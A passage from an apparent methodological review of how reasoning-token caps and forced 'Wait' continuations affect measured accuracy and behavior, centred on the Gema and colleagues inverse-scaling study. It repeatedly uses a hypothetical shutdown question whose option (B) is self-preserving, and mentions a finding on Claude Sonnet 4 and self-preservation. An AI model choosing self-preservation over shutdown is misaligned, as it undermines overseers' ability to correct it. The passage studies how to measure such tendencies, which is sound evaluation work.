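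The cap also affects some scenarios more than others. A simple request may take 200 tokens of reasoning, while a conflict between loyalty to a user and harm to a stranger may take 3,000, so a cap of 1,000 tokens interrupts only the second. If the measured behavior changes as the cap rises, the change comes from the scenarios that need long reasoning, and those may be where the unwanted behavior is most likely.

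Missing answers are a bigger problem here than in a math test, where researchers can reasonably count a run without an answer as a failure to solve the problem. A run without an answer to the shutdown question is neither self-preserving nor compliant. Suppose 60 of 100 runs finish within 500 tokens, and 12 of them choose the self-preserving answer, (B). The other 40 would take 3,000 tokens, and 24 of them would choose (B). With a cap of 1,000 tokens, the result depends on how the researcher treats those 40 runs.

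| Treatment of the 40 unfinished runs | Measured share of (B) |
|---|---|
| No cap, so all of them finish | 36% |
| Drop them | 20% |
| Count them as not choosing (B) | 12% |
| Force an answer, and half choose (B) | 32% |
| Force an answer, and all fall back on (A) | 12% |

Dropping the unfinished runs or counting them as harmless makes the model look safer than it is. Without their answers, the true share of harmful answers could be from 12% to 52%. Similarly, if an agent's run ends before it calls either the safe or the harmful tool, a program that checks only for harmful calls will record good behavior.

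The last row of the table shows a further risk with forced answers. If the model is cut off before its reasoning reaches an answer, it may give whatever answer its training has made most likely after the cue. On the shutdown question that might be (A), and on a harmful request it might be a refusal. The answer would then reflect the cue and the model's default more than the reasoning so far. A cue could also favor the unwanted answer, for instance if the model tends to pick the second option when forced to answer abruptly.

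Researchers can check whether the cue affects the answer by using it on traces that the model finished by itself. They would remove the model's own answer, add the cue, and see whether the model chooses the same letter. If it often switches from (B) to (A), the cue is changing the result even when the reasoning is complete. Agreement on finished traces would be reassuring, but the cue may have more influence on a model that is still undecided.

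## What happens when a model is not allowed to stop thinking?

Forced continuation makes a model keep reasoning past the point where it would normally stop. This tests whether the model would gain from longer reasoning, which a hard cap can't do. Accuracy rises in some experiments and falls in others, and some of the change comes from the model switching back and forth between answers. Researchers usually keep the model going by adding the word "Wait", which also hints that it has made a mistake. This hint is a particular problem in tests of what a model tends to do.

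### How forced continuation works

Muennighoff and colleagues introduced forced continuation with s1, as the half of budget forcing that lengthens reasoning:

1. Let the model reason as usual, and check each token that the software picks.
2. If it is the end-of-thinking token, discard it.
3. Add a string to the trace, usually "Wait".
4. Let the model continue from the longer trace.
5. Repeat until the model has tried to stop a set number of times or has written a set number of tokens. Then let it finish, and read the answer.

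In one example, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets two, and tries to stop. After "Wait" is added, it rereads the question, counts again, and answers three.

The rule in the last step determines which traces change. A set number of continuations lengthens every trace, while a minimum token count lengthens only the short ones. Some researchers use an exact token count, which also cuts off the long ones. Suppose a model naturally writes 1,000 tokens on easy questions and 6,000 on hard ones. An exact budget of 4,000 makes it write 3,000 more tokens on the easy questions and cuts it off 2,000 tokens early on the hard ones. A graph of accuracy against exact budgets therefore mixes the effects of lengthening and cutting off traces, with more cut off at small budgets and more lengthened at large ones.

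### The results from s1

When s1-32B was allowed to stop thinking on its own, it solved 50.0% of the 30 competition problems. Muennighoff and colleagues then blocked its first two, four or six attempts to stop, and its accuracy reached 56.7%, a gain of two problems. Accuracy had levelled off by six blocked attempts. The researchers also warn that blocking too many attempts can send the model into repetitive loops.

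They compared several strings, blocking the token twice in each case.

| What they added | Competition math (30 problems) | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forcing | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Nothing | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that "Wait" generally works best, but it beat "Hmm" by only one competition problem. Whether they added a word at all made a larger difference. When they blocked the end-of-thinking token and added nothing, the model got 14 fewer MATH-500 questions right than when it could stop on its own. On GPQA-Diamond, it got five fewer right with nothing added and four more right with any of the three words. So whether extra reasoning seemed to help or harm depended on what they added, although all of these differences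 are small.

### A rise and then a fall

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, tested forced continuation on three small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In one experiment, they varied how many times they added "Wait". The smallest model's accuracy on grade-school math rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens. In another, they set exact budgets from 256 to 16,384 tokens, which mix caps with forcing, and accuracy only declined. They treat the two results as the same trend, but the second lacks the initial rise.

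Their explanation is that more reasoning makes the model's answers more varied. They illustrate it with a simple model in which answers are points on a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve with variance $\sigma_\pi^2$, and the reward for an answer follows another bell curve with variance $\sigma_r^2$. If $d$ is the distance between the centers of the two curves, the average reward is

$$E[r] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi(\sigma_r^2+\sigma_\pi^2)}}\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2(\sigma_r^2+\sigma_\pi^2)}\right).$$

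When the model's typical answer is far from the best one, spreading the answers out at first raises the average reward, because more of them land near the best answer. Spreading them too far lowers it, because most then land far away on either side. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the average reward peaks at $\sigma_\pi^2 = d^2 - \sigma_r^2$. With $\sigma_r = 1$ and $d = 3$, for example, the average reward is 0.030 when the variance of the answers is 1, 0.081 when it is 8, and 0.038 when it is 100. If the typical answer is the best one ($d = 0$), more variance only lowers the reward.

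Ghosal and colleagues sampled several answers after each added "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is higher when answers are more spread out. On grade-school math, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as reasoning grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. They conclude that the early gains in accuracy come largely from randomness rather than better reasoning.

The entropy results fit the explanation but don't establish it. The bell-curve model assumes that extra reasoning spreads the answers without moving their center, which is the point in dispute. Entropy would also rise if the language model corrected some mistakes and made others, or if it got stuck in loops and then guessed. And a real gain in average accuracy means that more answers are right, whatever caused the gain.

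In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) left budget forcing out of their comparisons because they report that it lowers the performance of reasoning models. They instead lengthened reasoning with software that lets the model write a fixed number of tokens, deletes most of the earlier reasoning, and has the model continue from the question and the last part of the trace. The model can still end its reasoning at any point. Even without training for this procedure, the smallest model that Ghosal and colleagues had tested kept improving on competition problems after its performance with ordinary reasoning had leveled off. The procedure also removes text, so it changes more than length, but the result suggests that the harm in forcing experiments comes at least partly from overriding the model's decision to stop.

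### Repeated answers and changed answers

Wu examined what s1 does after each "Wait" in its published outputs, which contain up to seven. For most problems, the answer never changed. Accuracy was fairly steady up to the fourth "Wait", although the results on two problems changed. The model solved only the first of them after one "Wait" and only the second after two. Later, accuracy went up and down because the model kept changing its answer to a single problem. In the original experiment, forcing the model to continue gained two problems in total, so a few unstable answers can greatly affect the result.

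Wu also tested four other models, three times each, by adding "Wait" after the complete response and sending the whole conversation back. The first "Wait" left the answer unchanged in 70% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. DeepSeek-V3 often began its second continuation with a phrase such as "Let's re-check this", but 87% of the time that continuation was identical to the first. Raising the temperature reduced such copying and made most of the models less accurate. This method tests whether a model reconsiders an answer it has already given, which may differ from what it does when it is kept from finishing its trace.

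### The same switching can look like help or harm

Suppose each forced continuation turns 10% of right answers wrong and 20% of wrong answers right. If $p_k$ is the accuracy after $k$ continuations, then

$$p_{k+1} = 0.9\,p_k + 0.2\,(1-p_k) = 0.2 + 0.7\,p_k.$$

Accuracy stops changing when the model gains as many right answers as it loses. With a loss rate $a$ and a gain rate $b$, this happens at

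$$p^* = \frac{b}{a+b} = \frac{0.2}{0.3} \approx 67\%.$$

Every continuation moves accuracy 30% of the remaining way toward 67%, from whichever side it starts.

| Forced continuations | Task that starts at 50% | Task that starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 55.0% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| 4 | 62.7% | 69.9% |
| 6 | 64.7% | 68.2% |

The model switches answers at the same rates on both tasks, but a researcher would conclude that more thinking helps after testing only the first and report inverse scaling after testing only the second. On a task that starts at 67% accuracy, accuracy would stay flat even though each continuation changes about 13% of the answers.

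This example is too simple to explain all of the results. With constant rates, accuracy can't rise and then fall, as it did for Ghosal and colleagues. That would require the rates to change as the trace gets longer, or to differ between questions, so that accuracy rises quickly on some questions after the first check and falls slowly on others with each later one. Wrong answers to hard questions may also never become right. Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025), in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, found that adding three "Wait"s left a small model's accuracy at about 24% on competition problems, where the example would predict a large gain.

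The same arithmetic applies to the shutdown question. Suppose each continuation changes 10% of the (A) answers to (B), the self-preserving option, and 20% of the (B) answers to (A). With repeated continuations, the share of (B) answers moves toward 33%. A model that starts with 10% (B) answers rises to 17% after one continuation and seems to become more self-preserving as it thinks. A model that starts with 60% falls to 52% and seems to become safer.

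### Counting changes in both directions

Tracking each question separately reveals changes in a model's answers that average accuracy hides. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) recorded each model's answers at 32 exact budgets, from 500 to 16,000 tokens. They counted "positive flips" from wrong to right and "negative flips" from right to wrong. Between any two budgets, the change in the number of right answers equals the positive flips minus the negative flips.

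The paper's published counts don't match its reported accuracy. For one model on 60 competition problems, it reports that from 12,000 tokens onward, 24 answers flipped from wrong to right and 79 from right to wrong. That would be a net loss of 55 right answers, but the reported accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The method is sound, but the counts can't be right, so they are not evidence about when extra reasoning becomes harmful.

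Zhou and colleagues also compared forced traces with equally long traces that the model produced on its own. Accuracy fell with length at a similar rate in both groups, so they infer that forcing didn't cause the decline. But the long natural traces came mostly from harder problems, so difficulty could explain the decline in that group.

Ringel and colleagues tested a different string, which they had trained to improve answers. On grade-school math, three continuations changed about 7% of answers from wrong to right and 2% from right to wrong. On competition problems, 9% changed in each direction, so accuracy barely changed. Some of these changes may be sampling variation.

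### "Wait" is a hint

When a model writes "wait" without being prompted to, it has often made a mistake. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, gave models the start of a correct solution, or a copy of it with one arithmetic error, and checked whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. A version of the open model OLMo-3 trained with reinforcement learning wrote it after 73.7% of the starts with an error and 25.4% of the correct ones. If one in ten solutions contained an error at that point, about 24% of those followed by "wait" would contain one. A model that has learned this association may treat an inserted "Wait" as evidence that something is wrong.

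Such a hint can be useful on a math problem, because the model can check its work and keep a correct answer. The shutdown question has no calculation to check. If the model has settled on (A) and then gets a hint that (A) is wrong, the only other option is (B). The model could therefore give more self-preserving answers after "Wait" because it switches answers when its conclusion is questioned, and it might switch just as readily from (B) to (A).

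"Wait" doesn't always serve the same purpose in a model's reasoning. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes a "wait" that extends or revises unfinished reasoning from one that introduces a check after the right answer has become much more probable. An inserted "Wait" comes when the model is ready to answer, so it may only prompt a restatement. Some models hardly use the word. Kou and colleagues found four uses in almost 2.4 million tokens from Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, although the model solved 91.4% of MATH-500. For that model, "Wait" is unfamiliar text, so its effect is hard to predict.

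Other strings can have very different effects. Ringel and colleagues compared "Wait" with an explicit instruction to criticize the previous step and try again, using three continuations on grade-school math. They also trained a new token by rewarding correct, well-formatted answers to math problems, changing only the numbers that represent the token.

| Inserted text | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
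|---|---|---|
| No forcing | 78.1% | 78.4% |
| Instruction to criticize | 76.1% | 77.8% |
| "Wait" | 80.1% | 84.9% |
| Trained token | 83.7% | 93.8% |

The last three rows used the same number of forced continuations. The trained token also produced longer traces, so length may explain part of its advantage, but these differences are too large for the choice of text to be ignored. The trained token would not be a neutral choice for a propensity test, even though it has no ordinary meaning, because its training favored continuations that led to right answers in mathematics.

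Forcing can also affect whether the model gives its answer in the requested format. For the figures in the table, a program read the answers that were in that format, and a language model graded the rest. When Ringel and colleagues used only the program, "Wait" lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 66.0% to 62.9%, and the share of answers in the requested format fell from 83% to 77%. On the shutdown question, a similar effect would leave more responses without a readable letter, and excluding those responses could change the measured share of (B).

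### When the model had already finished

A model forced to continue after it has considered everything it is going to consider may produce thousands of tokens of repetition. The reasoning text can then double in length with little additional thinking, so a flat curve of behavior against length is weak evidence that reasoning has no effect on behavior.

Forcing a model to keep thinking helps more when the model stops too early. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes a model that had lost accuracy after further training and often ended its responses early. Adding "Wait" to responses that were short or lacked an answer recovered 41% of the extra accuracy loss after one kind of further training, but only 6.5% after another. The effect of forcing may therefore depend partly on whether the model would otherwise stop at a good point.

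### Inserted text and the model's own continuations

Researchers can also get longer traces without inserting text, by sampling many continuations from the model and selecting long ones. In decision-making tasks, Macar and colleagues compared inserting text with selecting sampled continuations that had the property they wanted. Inserted text had small and unstable effects compared with the selected continuations. Their study did not vary reasoning length, but an added "Wait" is also inserted text, so its effects could be unstable too.

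The equivalent for length would be to return to the point where the model stopped and sample the next token again until the model picks something other than the end-of-thinking token. If $P(x)$ is the original probability of token $x$, its probability among the continuations is

$$P(x \mid \text{not end}) = \frac{P(x)}{1-P(\text{end})}.$$

Suppose the end-of-thinking token has a probability of 95%, "Wait" 2%, "But" 1%, and all other tokens together 2%. Among the runs that continue past this point, 40% continue with "Wait", 20% with "But", and 40% with another token. Standard forced continuation would use "Wait" every time.

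The runs that stop and the runs that continue share the same question and the same trace up to that token, and only a random draw separates them. Comparing their answers therefore avoids confounding by difficulty or by anything that happened earlier in the run. But sorting the continuations by length reintroduces confounding, because runs whose reasoning becomes confused after that token tend to be long.

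Researchers can get exactly the same probabilities without discarding thousands of samples by blocking the end-of-thinking token for one step, adding no text, and sampling from the remaining tokens. The no-string condition in s1 was slightly different because it ran at a temperature of zero, so the next token wasn't chosen at random. The method also works badly when the model is almost certain to stop. If the end-of-thinking token has a probability of 99.99%, the remaining tokens may be stray punctuation or fragments that the model would almost never write, which may make the continuation poor. A study should report this probability at each point where it blocks the token.

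### Checks for a behavioral study

A study of the shutdown question that uses forced continuation should include one condition with no added string and several with different strings. These could include "Wait", more neutral openings such as "Next" or "So", and perhaps one that suggests the answer was right, such as "Yes". If (B) becomes more common only after "Wait", the change probably comes from the hint in that word. If it becomes more common after all the strings, there is a stronger case that the additional reasoning had an effect.

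The conditions should also add similar amounts of text. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), which tests how literally models read words such as "some" and "or", does this well. It compares a sentence about intent with a neutral sentence about careful reasoning and another about strict logic, all 26 tokens long. An earlier neutral sentence had only 16 tokens, so the paper reports that run separately.

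Researchers should count changes in both directions. If the number of (B) answers rises from 20 to 24 in 100 runs, four answers may have moved from (A) to (B), or 20 may have moved from (A) to (B) and 16 from (B) to (A). In the second case, the model's answers are unstable, and the net change is weak evidence of where more thought leads. To estimate how many changes are due to chance, researchers can also draw a second answer from each finished trace without any extra reasoning. Only changes beyond that baseline can count as effects of the continuation.

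### Which models allow it

Forcing a model to keep thinking requires the same write access as forcing it to answer, plus the ability to block a token. Researchers have this access with open-weight models that they run themselves, such as s1, the Qwen3 family and the smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Ringel and colleagues' trained token requires more access, because researchers have to add it to the model's vocabulary and adjust its representation.

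Outside researchers generally can't force the leading closed models to keep reasoning. Anthropic's interface, for example, returns only a summary of Claude's reasoning, so researchers have no original trace to extend. They can ask a model to reconsider its answer, as Wu did with four models, through almost any interface, but this adds a challenge to the conversation and doesn't extend the original reasoning. The published evidence on forced reasoning therefore comes mostly from models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, tested on mathematics. It is unclear whether much stronger models would respond the same way.

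## Do natural and controlled designs agree about inverse scaling?

The two designs often disagree. Gema and colleagues ran both on the same nine models and five kinds of task, for 45 combinations of model and task. Inverse scaling appeared under at least one design in 24 of these combinations, but under both in only eight. The sharpest disagreement was on logic puzzles, where all nine models did worse in their longer natural traces, but four did better when the researchers asked for longer reasoning.

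If confused runs are both long and wrong, that would explain much of this difference, because a natural design separates those runs from the others and a controlled design doesn't. The rest seems to come from how the requests are worded and from the different lengths the two designs cover.

### Three prompts

In all three of the paper's setups, the prompt asked the model to think step by step. The controlled prompt also included an approximate budget of thinking tokens (up to 16,384 for the Claude models), a keyword such as "think harder" or "ultrathink", and the line "YOU MUST USE ALL OF YOUR THINKING TOKENS". OpenAI's models got an effort level of low, medium or high instead of a number of tokens. The researchers also tested the other models with a budget of zero, where they prevented thinking. They ran each question three times per budget.

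The natural prompt didn't mention a budget, and the researchers collected five responses to each question.

The cautioned prompt gave a budget but added, "You don't need to use all of your thinking budget before answering". This setup used five budgets, from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, with three runs of each and no zero-budget condition. The paper gives cautioned results only for the Claude and OpenAI models.

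The controlled and cautioned graphs have one point per requested budget. Each point shows the average realized length and average accuracy of all the responses to that request. The natural graphs rank the five responses to each question by length and have one point per rank. (Claude's exact token counts were unavailable, so the researchers estimated them by running the traces through an OpenAI tokenizer.)

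Gema and colleagues call a trend inverse or positive if accuracy changes by more than 2 percentage points and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. They call it noisy if the intervals overlap and flat if the change is smaller. For grade prediction, the threshold is a 0.05 change in average error. The rule reduces each curve to a single label, which can hide its shape. Under controlled budgets, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 on logic puzzles rose, fell and rose again, but the paper's summary table lists both trends as positive.

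### The overall count

These are the models that showed inverse scaling, according to that summary table.

| Task | Controlled | Natural | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with probabilities as distractors | 3 (all Claude models) | 7 (all but o3-mini and o3) | 3 |
| Counting, with Python code as distractors | 3 (all Claude models) | 2 (Sonnet 4, Opus 4) | 2 |
| Predicting grades, no examples | 4 (Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1) | 2 (Sonnet 3.7, o3-mini) | 2 |
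| Predicting grades, with examples | 1 (o3-mini) | 1 (o3-mini) | 1 |
| Zebra puzzles | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Total out of 45 | 11 | 21 | 8 |

The paper's text, captions and tables are inconsistent in places. For DeepSeek-R1 on zebra puzzles under controlled budgets, the main text reports pronounced inverse scaling, but an appendix describes the trend as flat to noisy, and the summary table lists it as noisy. The appendix also describes Qwen3-32B as getting worse on the Python version of the counting task under controlled budgets, but the table lists that trend as noisy. The counts above follow the table because it applies one stated rule to every combination.

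The natural design showed almost twice as many inverse trends as the controlled design, but the excess came entirely from the zebra puzzles and the first counting task. On the other tasks, the controlled design showed as many or more.

### Counting with distractors

The counting questions are trivial, but they have irrelevant material in the middle. In an example from Gema and colleagues, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, and that a friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious apple and a Navel orange. It is then asked how many fruits it has. In the Python version, the friend runs a snippet of code and claims it is related to the fruits. There are 2,500 questions of each kind. Each question has one to five distractors, and the answer is always two.

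With probabilities as distractors, the Claude models got worse under both designs. Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to around 85% or 90% in each. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% in the natural design with five distractors, but stayed flat in the controlled one.

Ranking alone could explain the 40-point fall, since it produced a 50-point fall in the invented model with on-track and off-track runs. Gema and colleagues also ran R1 in a version compressed to four bits per weight, which might have made confused runs more common. Asking R1 to reason for longer didn't lower its accuracy, so the fall in the natural design is poor evidence that long reasoning harms R1 on this task.

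One of Opus 4's traces illustrates the failure. The question mentions a board game and a video game, probabilities of 13% and 61%, a likely maximum of 38 games, and a hint that the total is even. With no thinking, the model answered 2. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it concluded more than once that there were two games, but kept returning to the percentages and finally answered 26, which is 13 times 2.

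Gema and colleagues saw traces return to the distractors in this way under both designs, and they infer that the explicit instructions didn't cause it. That seems right, but an instruction to use every token could still make the problem worse, since a model with 16,000 tokens to fill on a question about two games may add calculations the question doesn't need.

On the Python version, the controlled design showed the larger effect. Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80% under controlled budgets and fell less in its natural traces. Claude Sonnet 3.7 got worse only under controlled budgets, while all three OpenAI models improved under those budgets. So natural length doesn't always exaggerate inverse scaling.

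R1's results also changed with the framing. In another version of the task, the question resembles a famous paradox, for instance by stating the chance that two people in a room share a birthday and then asking how many rooms there are. R1 and Opus 4 did worse on this version as their reasoning got longer, under both designs. In their traces, the models typically named the paradox and then applied a complicated solution to it. This version isn't in the summary table, so the evidence for this agreement is the paper's description of the graphs.

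The type of distractor also matters. When the researchers inserted remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment instead, accuracy under controlled budgets fell by at most 2 points. In the journal version, published in December 2025, Gema and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 200 questions that sounded more natural and had distractors related to the subject. Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 still got worse as the budget rose, so the effect doesn't depend on the stilted wording of the original templates.

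Ordinary arithmetic problems showed no inverse scaling under controlled budgets. However, the models wrote fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens on these problems even with large budgets, so the flat curves don't show what longer reasoning would have done.

### Predicting grades

In this task, the model predicts real students' grades, on a scale of 0 to 10, from details such as their hours of study and sleep, stress level and physical activity. Study time is the best single predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the actual grades. The prompt includes 0, 8 or 16 examples of other students.

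Without examples, four models got worse under controlled budgets, but only two did in natural traces. Gema and colleagues attribute the decline to models shifting their attention from study hours to plausible but less useful features such as sleep and stress. For one student whose grade was 7.3, Opus 4 predicted 7.2 with no thinking and 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens. With 16,384 tokens it predicted 5, mainly because the student reported nine hours of physical activity a day.

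The journal version of the paper gives the correlation between each model's predictions and study hours at every budget. These correlations may explain why the two designs disagree.

| Model | No thinking | Smallest budget or effort | Largest budget or effort | Natural result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.02 | Inverse |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.22 | Noisy |
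| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.10 | −0.16 | −0.19 | Noisy |
| o3-mini | not available | 0.15 | 0.21 | Inverse |

More than half of Opus 4's shift away from study hours, and nearly all of R1's, happened between no thinking and the smallest budget. These are also the two models that got worse only in the controlled design. The natural design has no condition without thinking, so it would miss a drop that happens when thinking is switched on. Sonnet 3.7 kept shifting as its budget grew, and it got worse in both designs.

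If this is right, the controlled trends for Opus 4 and R1 mostly compare thinking with not thinking, so they are weak evidence that 16,000 tokens of reasoning are worse than 1,000. The difference in behavior between thinking and not thinking is real, but the prompt changed too, since the zero-budget version included an instruction to answer directly.

The attention explanation doesn't fit o3-mini. Its predictions followed study hours slightly more closely at high than at low effort, and their correlation with the actual grades rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.13. Yet its average error grew. Perhaps its predictions became too high or too low overall, which would increase the error without affecting the correlation.

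R1's noisy natural result may not mean much, because R1 sometimes answered with the student's ID number instead of a grade. The researchers capped each such error at 1,000 points. With 500 students at each length rank, one such answer would add 2 points to the average error, which is 40 times the threshold for a trend.

Adding examples of other students removed the inverse scaling for every model except o3-mini, which still showed it under both designs. (According to some of the paper's captions, the examples removed it for all models.) With 16 examples, the correlation between Opus 4's predictions and study hours stayed between 0.84 and 0.88 at every budget. The traces suggest that models found the most similar student among the examples and adjusted that student's grade.

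Advice helped less than examples did. When Gema and colleagues added a statement that study hours are often the strongest predictor, all the tested models except Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B still got worse as their reasoning budgets grew. In the traces, models now relied too heavily on study hours and neglected the other features.

### Zebra puzzles

A zebra puzzle describes several people in a row, each with a different hobby, sport, drink and so on, and gives clues such as "The person at the 7th position is the tennis player". The model has to work out the position of the person with a particular characteristic. The test has 200 puzzles, with grids from 5 by 5 to 8 by 8.

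In the natural setup, accuracy fell with length for all nine models, which is unlikely to be noise. Each length rank contains one response per puzzle, so with accuracy near 50% the confidence interval is about 7 points either way, and two intervals separate only when accuracy differs by around 14 points. Under controlled budgets, the three Claude models and o3-mini improved, and the other five showed noisy trends.

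Gema and colleagues compared the shortest and longest natural traces and found that models tended to work through the clues systematically in the short ones, but tried many arrangements and kept questioning earlier deductions in the long ones. They suggest that an explicit budget may make a model less likely to explore in this undirected way, which would explain why they saw less inverse scaling in the controlled setup.

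They illustrate this with two traces for one puzzle, in which a football team's supporter stands at position 8. In the shorter trace, of 6,205 tokens, the model placed the supporter correctly. In the longer one, of 21,774 tokens, it ran into contradictions and moved groups of people back and forth. Toward the end it considered the correct arrangement, but it answered position 5. The example describes a confused run well, but it doesn't show that the model would have done better if someone had stopped it after 6,000 tokens.

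The two designs also covered different lengths. By the paper's estimate, filling in the smallest grid takes about 2,500 tokens and the largest about 6,400, although a question may need only part of the grid. A model that followed a request for 1,024 tokens would often have had too little room, so accuracy may have improved with larger budgets partly because the model had enough room to finish. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 also wrote longer traces with no budget than when told to use every token, so accuracy could rise over the lengths that the controlled setup covered and fall beyond them. However, both models recovered at their longest controlled lengths, which is somewhat at odds with this explanation.

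### Is it confusion?

One commenter objected that the paper controls for question difficulty but not for confusion in a particular run, so confusion might be causing both the reasoning length and the errors in all of its graphs.

The objection doesn't apply to the controlled graphs. Each point averages all responses to a given request, confused or not, so the graphs never compare long responses to a request with short ones. Confusion can lower the whole curve, but it can change its slope only if larger requests produce more confusion, in which case the confusion is part of the request's effect. The same is true of the paper's finding about Claude Sonnet 4 and self-preservation, which also comes from the controlled setup.

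The objection is correct about the natural graphs, because ranking removes only differences in question difficulty. Wang and Reid's same-plan pairing would also remove much of the confusion, but nobody appears to have applied it to these tasks.

Confusion can even make accuracy fall with length in the natural design but rise with length in the controlled one. The invented model from earlier stays on track in 70% of its runs and writes four times as much in the rest. Suppose a request for longer reasoning doubles the length of every trace, and the extra length lets the model recover in some of the off-track runs, raising accuracy across those runs from 30% to 50%.

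| | Short request | Long request |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 1,900 tokens | 3,800 tokens |
| Accuracy of all runs | 72% | 78% |
| Accuracy of the shortest of five runs | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy of the longest of five runs | 40% | 57% |

Accuracy would rise by 6 points in a controlled graph but fall by at least 33 points in a natural one, whichever row of lengths the model would have chosen by itself. More reasoning helps this model, even though its longest answers are its least accurate. The zebra results for the three Claude models and o3-mini show the same pattern.

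This explanation is compatible with the one about budgets curbing exploration, but the two lead to different predictions. If confusion is the main cause, ranking the three controlled responses to each puzzle at each budget by length should also give a falling curve. If explicit budgets prevent the wandering, that curve should be much flatter than the natural one. The controlled experiment already produced the responses needed for this test.

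### Where the cautioned setup falls

The cautioned setup is a controlled design with a gentler prompt. The researcher still chooses the budget, and each point averages all the responses at that budget, so confusion within a budget can't produce its slopes either. The setup is therefore useful for checking whether the capital letters and keywords in the main controlled prompt affect the results.

The summary table omits the cautioned setup, so the results below come from an appendix. They cover cases where the natural and controlled setups differed.

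| Task | Model | Cautioned result as the budget grows | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, probabilities | o4-mini | Stays accurate | Controlled |
| Counting, Python | Sonnet 3.7 | Stable | Natural |
| Counting, Python | OpenAI models | Better | Controlled |
| Grades, no examples | Opus 4 | Worse, but less than in the controlled setup | Controlled |
| Zebra puzzles | Sonnet 3.7 | Better | Controlled |
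| Zebra puzzles | Sonnet 4, Opus 4 | Rises, falls, rises again | Controlled |
| Zebra puzzles | o3 | Stable | Controlled |
| Zebra puzzles | o3-mini, o4-mini | Worse | Natural |

The cautioned setup mostly agrees with the controlled one, as we would expect if confusion causes much of the inverse scaling in natural traces. The exceptions need a different explanation. For Sonnet 3.7 on the Python task, the decline in the controlled setup may have depended on the demand to use every token or on the condition without thinking, neither of which is part of the cautioned setup.

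The zebra results for o3-mini and o4-mini are harder to reconcile. Both did worse with larger optional budgets, but o3-mini clearly did better with higher effort in the controlled setup. Two ways of requesting more reasoning thus had opposite effects on the same model and puzzles, much as the different instructions did in s1. The models may have largely ignored the optional budgets, in which case their reasoning lengths would have barely differed and the slope would reflect little about length. In any case, o3-mini's improvement under controlled budgets can't safely be taken as evidence that longer reasoning helps in general.

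Gema and colleagues conclude from the three prompts that inverse scaling is robust to how they phrase the request. This holds for the Claude models on the counting task with probabilities, but the claim is too broad because the direction of the trend on the zebra puzzles depends on the prompt.

### The findings that survive

Eight combinations of model and task show inverse scaling under both main designs, and the appendix describes all eight as getting worse in the cautioned setup too:

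- Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 on counting with probabilities.
- Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 on counting with Python code.
- Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini on predicting grades without examples.
- o3-mini on predicting grades with examples.

Agreement between the designs is better evidence than a larger sample from either one, because they have different weaknesses. For Opus 4 on the counting task, confusion could explain only the natural result, and the order to use every token could explain only the controlled one. Both results could still be misleading for separate reasons, but the cautioned results make this less likely. The cautioned results also show that the decline isn't only a difference between thinking and not thinking, since every cautioned budget allows thinking.

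Of the 13 combinations that got worse with longer reasoning only in natural traces, nine involve zebra puzzles and four involve counting with probabilities. For these combinations, a long trace is a sign that the answer may be wrong, but it doesn't show that the model should reason less. On the counting task, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B improved under controlled budgets, though mainly between no reasoning and a little, after which their accuracy leveled off.

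Eight out of 45 also can't tell us how common inverse scaling is, because Gema and colleagues designed or chose these tasks to reveal it after finding little of it on existing benchmarks, and because the models date from the first half of 2025. The surviving cases show that longer reasoning can make some models less accurate on simple questions, for reasons other than question difficulty or runs that happened to go badly.

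## Do other studies find the same disagreement?

One large study does, for a different outcome. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether a model that fails at a task tends to fail in the same way each time. Errors varied much more in runs that happened to be long. When the researchers requested more reasoning, errors varied slightly less in every model but one. (Gema also led the study of inverse scaling, so the two studies aren't fully independent.)

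### Consistent and scattered errors

An AI system could be dangerous because it consistently pursues the wrong goal, or because it pursues no consistent goal. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) called the second kind of behavior a "hot mess" and conjectured that more intelligent agents are more prone to it.

To test this, Hägele and colleagues split a model's error on a question into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average response and the right answer, and variance is the spread of the responses around their own average. The study's main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

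$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}.$$

One version of the measure, which uses the Brier score, is easy to work out by hand. Write each response to a four-option question as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Let $y$ be the right answer in this form, $f_r$ the $r$-th of $R$ responses, and $\bar f$ their average. Then

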